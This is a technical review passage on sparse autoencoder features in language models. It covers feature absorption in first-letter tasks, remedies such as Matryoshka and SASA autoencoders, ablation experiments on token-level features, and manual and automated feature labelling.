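*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used probes of this kind to check the letter features in hundreds of autoencoders. The prompts give the model a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, then ask for the first letter of a new word, such as "dog". Gemma-2-2B does this well for tokens of any length, but gets worse at spelling the whole word as tokens get longer.

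The researchers trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the residual stream vector at the word itself, using 80 per cent of the tokens, and evaluated everything on the rest. They tested the GemmaScope residual stream autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and trained their own on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

For each letter, they picked the feature whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe direction. One or two features usually stood out clearly. They then treated that feature as a classifier, which says "yes" when it fires, and measured its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that really start with the letter. Recall is the share of all tokens starting with the letter on which it fires. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

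$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

No autoencoder's letter features matched the probes. Features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0.

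### The missing "short"

The GemmaScope dictionary for layer 3 with 16,384 features and an L0 of 59 has a clear feature for words starting with S, number 6510, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt with a series of these words, it fired on all of them except " short". The probe classifies " short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the first-letter information is present.

Feature 1085, a single-token feature for "short" in its various forms, fired instead. Its decoder vector also points slightly in the S direction, with a cosine similarity to the probe of 0.12, about a fifth of 6510's. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream as 6510 would have.

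To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set the active features to zero one at a time and measured how far the logit for the correct letter stood above the average for the other 25. Removing feature 1085 reduced this lead by more than 6, while the effect of every other feature was well below 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing the S direction from feature 1085, the feature's effect largely disappeared. So the model got the first letter from the small S component of the "short" feature.

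### Why one feature is cheaper than two

A small example shows why training produces this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{h}$ the direction for the token "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word starts with S, so the activation vector at " short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$.

The obvious way to represent this is with one feature for each direction, both with an activation of 1. The autoencoder could instead merge the two directions into a single feature for "short". If decoder vectors have length 1, the merged feature's decoder vector is $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h})/\sqrt{2}$, and the feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to reproduce $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}$.

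| Features active at " short" | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate letter and word features | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged feature only | 1 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ | 0 |
| Merged feature and letter feature | 2 | 2.41 | 1 |

The merged feature alone reconstructs the vector perfectly. If an autoencoder penalizes the sum of activations, using the merged feature lowers the penalty by about $0.59\alpha$ each time "short" occurs. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its $k$ places for another feature. The letter feature must not fire alongside the merged one, because together they would add the S direction twice, as the last row shows.

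The letter feature's encoder can produce this exception with the vector $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{h}$. If a word such as "sand" has no feature of its own, the dot product is $(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{s} = 1$, and the letter feature fires. For "short", the dot product is $(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{h})\cdot(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}) = 0$, so it does not fire. The feature's decoder vector is still $\mathbf{s}$, so someone who looked only at the decoder would see a perfect S feature.

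Partial merging also pays. If the "short" feature takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the S direction, the letter feature only has to fire at $1-\delta$, and the total cost is

$$C(\delta) = 1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to $\sqrt{2}$ at $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the decoder vector can grow longer, so the cost falls all the way to 1. In both versions every small step towards merging lowers the loss, which is the kind of path that gradient descent follows.

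They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on a slightly larger set of features, so it doesn't require an L1 penalty.

Absorption in these experiments was sometimes partial. In one experiment, the strength of the general feature varied. When the specific feature was also present, the general one fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it stopped firing when its true strength fell to 0.75. Some absorption remained even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time.

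In a real dictionary, the S feature remains because many S-words have no feature of their own. If common words get their own features first, as we would expect from the loss, the words the S feature misses will often be fairly common, and a larger dictionary should have more of them.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a shared feature such as "fruit" replaces the features for apple, banana and pear. If $k$ of these are active at once, each with strength $\alpha$, replacing them with the shared feature adds $k\alpha^2$ to the error and reduces the number of active features by $k-1$. This lowers the total loss once the penalty per active feature exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. A token is only ever one word, so $k = 1$ and the threshold is never finite, which means that by this formula a letter feature should never replace the features for individual words.

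### Absorption and feature splitting

Feature splitting can also leave a dictionary without one feature that covers a whole letter, but it causes less trouble. In a GemmaScope dictionary for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found two features for the letter L. Feature 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and feature 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". Each has a simple, accurate label, and together they cover the letter.

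The researchers detect splits by training a probe on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They count any increase in F1 above 0.03 as a split. Adding the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 for L, while no additional feature raised it by as much as 0.01 for N.

No such rule describes the words that an absorbed letter feature misses. They are whichever words have features that absorbed the letter's direction. Adding the "short" feature to the probe would recover only one of these words.

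### A label that is right and incomplete

Suppose 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary start with S, and a feature fires on 700 of them and on 20 other tokens. Its precision is 97 per cent (700/720) and its recall is 70 per cent (700/1,000). These invented numbers give an F1 of 0.81, the same as feature 6510's.

A feature with 70 per cent precision and 97 per cent recall would have the same F1, but its faults would be easier to spot, because the wrong words would appear among the examples on which it fires. The 300 words that the first feature misses never appear among its examples, so someone has to find them by going through a list of S-words and checking which ones activate the feature. A label written from a feature's top examples can therefore be almost perfectly precise and still give a false picture of when the feature fires.

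If the S-words the feature misses are common ones, its recall is lower on ordinary text than when measured over the vocabulary.

Absorption would also limit how well someone can use a letter feature to change the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues tried this by switching off the feature for a word's first letter and switching on the feature for another letter. It worked completely for some words and had no effect on others, as we would expect if some words get their first letter from a feature of their own.

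### Counting the absorbed words

A missed word isn't necessarily an absorbed one, so Chanin and colleagues count it only if it passes several tests. All the main features for the letter, including any that result from splitting, must be off, while the probe still classifies the word correctly. The researchers then estimate what would happen to the model's answer if they removed each of the other active features. The one with the largest effect must lead the next by at least 1.0, and its decoder vector must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction. The absorption rate for a letter is

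$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

By this measure, the researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, varied a lot between letters, and showed no clear trend across layers. They chose their cut-offs by inspection, but report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results.

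The measure probably underestimates the problem because it doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several features share the letter's direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, attention moves information about the first letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a feature at the word itself no longer affects the answer.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also reports that absorption increases with dictionary size and sparsity. But in ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50, the best features for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of its words, and no other feature had absorbed the rest. These dictionaries had no real letter feature, so low recall alone is not evidence of absorption.

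The results also depend heavily on what counts as a letter feature. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the same task to test a hierarchical dictionary, accepts any feature with an F1 above 0.4. A feature that never fires on a wrong word would reach 0.4 by firing on a quarter of the right ones.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each of which contains all the smaller ones. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

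$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, and the last term revives inactive features.

In the "short" example, suppose the letter feature is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature is only in the largest. If the letter feature doesn't fire at " short", the smallest dictionary can't represent the S direction there, and its squared error rises by 1. The loss therefore penalises this failure to fire, which lowers an ordinary autoencoder's loss. This protection works only if the two features first appear in different dictionaries, since features that first appear in the same one can still merge.

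On artificial data with a known hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption, while a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true features. They also report that Matryoshka autoencoders showed significantly less absorption on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, though reconstruction was slightly worse and training took modestly longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the benchmark results similarly but argues that Matryoshka training doesn't fully solve the problem.

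A later comparison is much less favourable. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder, including their own method, SASA, on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each had 24,576 decoder vectors and was trained on 300 million tokens of text. The table gives what they call full absorption, in which all the main features are off and another feature supplies at least 40 per cent of the vector's component along the probe direction. The last three columns apply the same test to families of words such as weekdays and colours.

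| Autoencoder | Letters, L0 60 | Letters, L0 120 | Letters, L0 240 | Families, L0 60 | Families, L0 120 | Families, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% | 27.1% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| BatchTopK | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 27.2% |
| Matryoshka | 19.3% | 35.0% | 46.6% | 18.0% | 25.2% | 22.3% |
| SASA | 16.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 0.8% |

Dalili and Mahdavi find that the Matryoshka autoencoder has by far the most absorption on first letters at an L0 of 120 or 240. At 60 it has slightly less than TopK, and the same is true when they halve or double the dictionary size. This conflicts with Bussmann and colleagues, who report less absorption across a wide range of sparsity levels. The two tests used different language models, and differences in training could also matter.

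The effect of sparsity is also unclear. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption falls as L0 rises, but in this table first-letter absorption rises with L0 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Dalili and Mahdavi's test doesn't involve removing features, and it covers one layer of a smaller model. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

### Features with several dimensions

SASA replaces single decoder vectors with groups of six. For each token, the autoencoder keeps the groups that respond most strongly and switches off the rest, but all six numbers in an active group can be nonzero. Dalili and Mahdavi developed it for concepts that seem to need several dimensions, such as the months, whose vectors form a ring in Mistral-7B. One group can represent both "this is a month" and which month it is, so a separate feature for March that takes over the general direction offers less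 benefit.

SASA had the lowest full absorption on first letters in eight of the nine combinations of dictionary size and L0 that the researchers tested. They also measured mean absorption, which includes cases where the main features fire too weakly. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in only four of the nine combinations, and in two of those its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. With 12,288 decoder vectors and an L0 of 60, ordinary TopK had clearly lower mean absorption than SASA, at 11.0 per cent against 15.9.

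SASA's reconstructions are less accurate than those of the other autoencoders. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the model's activations with SASA's reconstructions at an L0 of 120, the model kept 98.7 per cent of its predictive performance, on a scale where deleting the activations gives zero. It kept 99.6 or 99.7 per cent with the other autoencoders, so SASA loses three to four times as much. SASA's groups are also harder to describe. A language model given only a group's label predicted whether the group was active with 83.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for the other autoencoders' features.

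The comparison isn't perfectly even, because SASA's training included a warm-up period and normalised inputs and the other methods had neither. On Mistral-7B, SASA reduced full absorption from 17.0 to 4.4 per cent. That reduction can't be credited to the grouping alone, because the published autoencoder used for comparison had twice as many decoder vectors as SASA and an L0 of 285 instead of 80.

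### Changing the loss in other ways

A merged feature's decoder vector is partly parallel to the letter feature's, so penalising similarity between decoder vectors might discourage merging. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) found that such a penalty didn't help with a related problem in a very small model, where the autoencoder learned combinations such as "red triangle" instead of separate features for colour and shape. One version of the penalty left the combinations in place. The other sometimes made two decoder vectors collapse onto each other, because moving them apart would have temporarily increased the penalty.

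*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses a more selective penalty. A second, smaller autoencoder is trained to rebuild each decoder vector from a few shared parts, and the main autoencoder is penalized for vectors that are easy to rebuild. This penalty should apply to a "short" vector with an S component. On GPT-2 large, the correlations between features' firing fell by 7.5 per cent on average and label scores rose by 7.6 per cent, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent.

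These results don't show whether absorption fell, and the drop in correlations could even come from more absorption. The S feature would normally fire every time the "short" feature does, but absorption stops the two from ever firing together, so more of it could lower the average correlation.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a method that disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It is less obvious why this would help with first letters, since "short" starts with S whatever words surround it.

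*C²R* (2026) adds a penalty on pairs of features, computed over a whole batch of tokens. Such a penalty might act too weakly on rare features, so the researchers compared absorption across the 26 letters on Gemma-2-2B. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and the rate rose slightly with letter frequency (a rank correlation of 0.40). The researchers take this as evidence that the penalty works for rare features too. But we would expect low rates for these letters even without the penalty, because few words start with Q or X, and so few can have a feature that absorbs the letter.

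### Beyond first letters

Absorption also affects features that represent meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature.

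Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. At an L0 of 120, mean absorption in the three ordinary designs was 46 to 55 per cent, compared with 22 to 38 per cent for first letters. The family results vary a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for TopK, but absorption is clearly not limited to first letters.

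The remedies carry over less reliably. SASA's advantage is larger on families than on letters, although part of this may come from the scoring, which credits SASA with a whole group of six vectors and the other methods with one feature at a time. Varying SASA's group width shows the problem more directly, because it involves only one method. With 12,288 decoder vectors and an L0 of 30, narrowing the groups from six vectors to two reduced mean absorption on first letters from 14.9 to 7.7 per cent but raised it on families from 7.9 to 19.3 per cent. Tuning the group width on first letters alone would therefore have increased absorption on families such as weekdays and colours.

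These families are still lists of particular words, so absorption can be counted. The sparsity argument applies to any general feature with a narrower one that always accompanies it, so abstract features probably have gaps too. Finding these gaps would require a separate way to decide where each feature should fire.

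## What removing a token-level feature does to the model

A label such as "fires on lock" describes when a feature is active, and it can be accurate even if the model never uses what the feature represents. Researchers test whether the model uses it by switching the feature off and seeing how the predictions change, which is called ablation. Most ablation experiments on token-level features concern single-token features in models of at most nine billion parameters. They suggest that the model usually uses these features, though often only slightly.

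### Switching a feature off

Setting a feature's activation to zero removes its decoder vector from the reconstruction. But the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is never perfect, and putting it in place of the real activation $\mathbf{x}$ would change the model's behaviour even with every feature left on. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which ablates features involved in learning from examples in the prompt, avoids this by adding the reconstruction error back:

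$$\mathbf{x}' = (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i) + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

So if a "lock" feature has an activation of 8, the researcher subtracts eight times its decoder vector from the residual stream at that token and runs the remaining layers as usual. The result is the change in the logit of the associated token $t$:

$$\Delta_t = z_t(\mathbf{x}') - z_t(\mathbf{x}) .$$

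A change of −0.1 lowers the odds of that token by about 10 per cent, since $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$.

Logits score the *next* token, so at the word "lock", $\Delta_t$ measures how much removing the feature lowers the model's score for a second "lock" coming next. This is an odd thing to measure for most words.

### Lower logits in 178 of 208 layers

Cho and colleagues ran this test on every layer in seven combinations of model and autoencoder. They picked features with the decoder test, which also identifies the token associated with each feature. They removed each feature wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and averaged the change in its token's logit. They excluded features that fired at fewer than five positions.

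As controls, the researchers removed other features from the same autoencoder whose average activations were within a factor of two of the single-token features'. A layer counts as significant if removing single-token features lowered the logit more than removing the controls did, after correcting for 208 tests. DeepSeek-R1-8B, in the table, is a reasoning model built on Llama. The last column gives a measure the researchers call recovery.

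| Model | Autoencoders | Significant layers | Median change in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
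| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Twenty-four of the 30 layers without a significant fall are in Gemma-3-1B. The only one in Llama is the last layer, which has just one feature to test.

Most of these falls are tiny. The median reduction in the token's odds is about 0.25 per cent for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B and 31 per cent for Llama. In some layers the average fall is much larger than the median (−0.475 in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B), so a minority of features must account for most of the effect. A test on this many features can detect a very small difference, so "causally necessary" is a strong description of a typical feature.

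The controls may also make the difference look clearer than it is. Cho and colleagues measured them at the positions where the single-token feature fires. A random feature is inactive at most positions, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. That could be why at least 99.96 per cent of controls left the token's rank almost unchanged.

The way Cho and colleagues chose the features may also have affected their results. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a decoder vector that points along the embedding of "lock" also raises the logit for "lock". Subtracting that vector should lower the logit even if no later layer uses it. To test this, they compared single-token features with other features whose decoder vectors are about as similar to the same token's embedding. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the median change was +0.00004 for 315 closely matched controls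 and −0.0032 for the single-token features.

So similarity to the embedding doesn't seem to be enough by itself, but close matches are rare. Llama's layer 1 had none. The nearest available features there were much less similar to the embedding, but removing them still lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for single-token features. A good part of the effect in that layer is therefore not specific to single-token features.

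### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, removing a late feature lowers the token's final logit more than removing an early one. For GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the average change goes from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last quarter. For BatchTopK, it goes from −0.006 to −0.182. A late feature acts on the output almost directly, while an early feature's contribution passes through many layers that can rewrite or cancel it.

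Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the token through the layers after the removal. By this measure, removing early features caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as removing late ones. They conclude that early features anchor later computation, while late features shape the output.

But an early feature also has more layers after it to disrupt. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it on average, and a feature in the last quarter has about three. If the total sums the disruption over all later layers, we would expect it to be roughly seven times larger for early features even if early and late features disrupted each layer equally.

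Llama doesn't follow the Gemma pattern. Its average change is largest in layer 1, at −1.83, and shrinks to −0.11 by layer 30. Llama has separate input embedding and output unembedding matrices, so subtracting a vector along a token's input embedding doesn't necessarily lower that token's output logit directly. The large early effect probably comes from later layers using the vector, so it is better evidence that the model uses the feature than an equal drop in Gemma would be.

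### Which words are affected most

Removing features for numbers and digits did the most damage, followed by function words such as "the".

| Kind of token | Features | Average change in logit | Share changed by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
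| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

These figures combine six models and all the layers tested, so a category could look important because more of its features come from Llama or from late layers, where the falls are larger. The measure may also favour digits, because a digit often follows another digit while a noun rarely follows itself. Such repetition wouldn't explain the result for function words.

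### Are LlamaScope's features redundant?

Cho and colleagues conclude that the model relies on GemmaScope and BatchTopK features, while other features can replace LlamaScope's. Their main evidence is the recovery column in the first table. A feature counts as recovered if, after its removal, the token's rank among all possible next tokens is no more than twice its former value. A token that ranked 40th, for example, can fall as far as 80th. Between 96 and 98 per cent of LlamaScope features meet this criterion.

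The paper tests LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other two collections, GemmaScope and BatchTopK, only on Gemma. Its abstract says the contrast appears on the same base model, but only GemmaScope and BatchTopK share base models. The difference between LlamaScope and either of them could come from the language model.

"Recovery" is also a misleading name. The researchers compute the token's rank with the logit lens in the same layer as the removal, before any later layer has run, so a high figure means that the removal barely changed the rank, not that the token dropped and then recovered.

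Llama's use of separate vocabulary matrices for input and output could explain this even if its features aren't redundant. Removing a "lock" vector immediately lowers the rank of "lock" in Gemma, but in Llama the rank can stay the same even if later layers depend on the vector. Llama's final logits also fall further than those of any Gemma model, which is hard to reconcile with its features being redundant.

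The type of autoencoder still seems to matter, since recovery on Gemma-3-1B is 91 per cent with GemmaScope and 68 per cent with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features, mostly on Gemma-2-2B, with both features in a pair representing the same token. The recovery rates were nearly equal, but removing the BatchTopK feature moved the token down 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature.

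### What the activation-function control rules out

The BatchTopK features are stronger, possibly because they compete for a limited number of places, so the ones selected might each carry more information. GemmaScope's JumpReLU features don't compete in this way.

To isolate the effect of competition for places, the researchers compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with the same number of features on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing a JumpReLU feature lowered its token's rank by 311 on average, compared with 200 for a TopK feature (p = 0.036, from 142 matched tokens). This difference is in the opposite direction to the BatchTopK result, so competition for places can't be the whole explanation.

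The remaining differences, such as training data, dictionary size and the scaling of decoder vectors, can have a large effect. In the same layer, removing a feature from a community-trained JumpReLU autoencoder typically multiplied the token's rank by about 4.2, compared with 1.4 for GemmaScope, although both use the same activation function. But neither control includes LlamaScope, so they can't show why its features behave differently.

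Sparsity also changes the result. In TopK autoencoders on that layer, the average change was −0.152 with 25 active features per token and −0.036 with 100. The language model is the same in both cases, so a single-token feature can look four times as important only because the autoencoder uses fewer features per token. In JumpReLU autoencoders, the change was about −0.04 at every sparsity level.

The choice of autoencoder matters more for function words than for code and mathematics tokens, such as "operatorname". For code and mathematics tokens, removing a GemmaScope feature disturbed nearly the same number of later layers as removing its BatchTopK counterpart in 93 per cent of pairs. For function words, this was true of only 29 per cent.

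### Comparing features at the same position

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng tested up to 100 features per layer that met their "semantic" criteria in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they ran the model on the passage where the feature fires most strongly, cut off at the token where it peaks. They then removed the feature and measured the change in the logit of the token it promotes most. The control was a feature that met none of the criteria, fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length.

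Removing the token-aligned feature changed the logit more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The changes were also much larger than the averages from Cho and colleagues, as the table shows for some of the layers tested in both studies.

| Model and layer | Cho and colleagues, average change | Liu and Deng, median size of change | Liu and Deng, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | −0.012 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
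| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.209 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | −0.403 | 7.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −0.988 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | −0.414 | 3.74 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | −0.108 | 4.64 | 0.09 |

Part of the gap comes from testing each feature at its peak instead of averaging over every position where it fires. The features also differ. In Llama, Liu and Deng picked features that line up with the output matrix, and the effects of these features grow with depth. Features that line up with the input embeddings have smaller effects in later layers.

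The controls in this experiment are also imperfect, because Liu and Deng matched only the length of the decoder vector, while the size of what they removed is that length times the activation. In GemmaScope every decoder vector has length 1, so the matching has no effect. The token-aligned feature is at its peak, while its control just happens to be active and is probably much weaker. If the activations differed tenfold, that could account for most of the elevenfold gap in Llama's layer 16, but not for the gap of more than 200-fold in Gemma's layer 40. Liu and Deng also report only the size of the change in the logit, not how often it fell.

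### When later layers make up for a loss

A feature may be important even if removing it lowers the logit only slightly, because later parts of the model can offset the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, the effect of another layer increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

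Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components already counteract the signal in the intact model, roughly in proportion to its strength. In their account, removing the signal also removes this counteraction, and nothing new switches on. For example, if a component adds 5 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 2, removing the first component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 3.

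Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four models on a true-or-false task. The contributions of 68 of them changed reliably with the strength of the signal, and 52 of those opposed the signal. These components are neurons and similar directions in the models' weights rather than autoencoder features, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features compensate in the same way. If they do, that could partly explain why removing early features in Gemma has so little effect on the final logit.

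Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting many components to zero is arbitrary. It is less arbitrary for a sparse feature, which is zero on most tokens. But a "lock" feature is rarely zero on the word "lock", so removing it there still puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

### Does a lower logit confirm the label?

Liu and Deng note that ablation tests what a feature adds to the residual stream, not which inputs activate it. If ablating a feature lowers the logit for "lock", that is evidence that the feature promotes "lock", but it can't confirm that the feature fires on "lock", which is what most labels describe.

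The token a feature fires on can easily differ from the token it predicts. Cho and colleagues give an example from layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where GemmaScope and BatchTopK both have a feature for the token "al". Removing the feature lowers the logit for "al" by 0.38 in GemmaScope and by 2.72 in BatchTopK. But Neuronpedia labels the GemmaScope feature "the word et", while its label for the BatchTopK feature mentions the citation abbreviation "et al." The GemmaScope feature probably fires on "et" and predicts "al". If so, the ablation is evidence that the feature predicts "al", and it would be misleading to cite it as evidence that the feature fires on "al".

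Amplifying a token-level feature in an early layer can make the model write a word that would follow the token, rather than the token itself. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified 100 sampled features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B instead of removing them. One feature in layer 8 fires mainly on "primary", but amplifying it barely made the model more likely to write "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

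The label "fires on primary" is right, and the model responds to the feature. An ablation that measured only the logit for "primary" could miss this response, because the feature affects the prediction of the word after "primary". Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of the model mostly behave this way, while features in the last third mostly promote tokens other than the ones that activate them. One feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", although none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are forms of that word.

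The choice of output to measure can therefore decide the result. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature from Gemma-2-2B, they found a fall of more than 6 in the first-letter task. This is one chosen example, but the fall is hundreds of times the average effect that Cho and colleagues report for early features in the same model. The difference is that the answer in the first-letter task depended on the word.

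Letter and fragment features have had much less testing. The decoder test selects only features for which one token stands out, so it excludes a feature for all words starting with S. That token can be a word fragment, so Cho and colleagues probably removed some fragment features, but they don't report separate results for those.

Even a direct test of a letter feature would not establish that its label is correct, because the test averages the effect of removal only over positions where the feature fires. Removing an S feature could lower the logit for S at "sand" and every other word it fires on, but the average would be the same whether the feature misses only "short" or hundreds of S-words.

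## How features are labelled

Most labels on Neuronpedia describe the text that makes a feature fire, but the person or language model that wrote each label saw only a small part of that text. The choice of passages matters a lot for token-level features, because a feature that fires on a word fragment can look like it fires on a topic if all the passages shown are about the same thing.

### Reading examples by hand

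In the oldest method, a person reads passages on which the feature fires and writes down what the passages have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a version in which the person then judges the explanation against a fixed set of criteria.

Even a rare feature fires on too many examples for a person to read them all. Neuronpedia's page for feature 8806 in GPT-2 small, which seems to represent the word "letter", draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. The feature fires on 0.013 per cent of them, which is roughly 400. The 20 strongest examples are about a twentieth of these, and the other 380 may look different. Careful readers therefore also look at examples where the feature fires moderately or weakly, as Riggs did for his dollar feature.

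People have an advantage in labelling token-level features because they can see the letters and write new sentences to test a guess. However, at the two minutes per feature that Riggs spent on most of his list, labelling a single layer of GPT-2 small would take over 800 hours.

### Asking a language model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 automatically. Neuronpedia adapted their method for autoencoder features, and *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the adapted version. The labelling model receives the feature's top five passages, each written as a list of tokens with a scaled activation beside every token. It then completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". Both automatic labels for feature 8806 were made this way, one by GPT-3.5 Turbo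 and the other by GPT-4o mini, and they have nearly the same meaning.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) made the examples easier to read. They showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B. They kept the text whole, put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires, and listed the activation strengths after each excerpt.

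They also compared ways of choosing the excerpts. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific, but often failed to cover passages where the feature fired weakly. Using excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths covered more of those passages, but sometimes made the labels too broad to be useful. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, while excerpts from the whole range led to a vague one about words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity. The vague label predicted the feature's behaviour barely better than chance.

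Neuronpedia also offers a version of this method, but Boggust and colleagues report that it uses only the top 20 passages. Labels from that version therefore don't benefit from the wider sample.

The main appeal of automatic labels is that they are cheap. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. It also reports that the labels resemble human-written ones.

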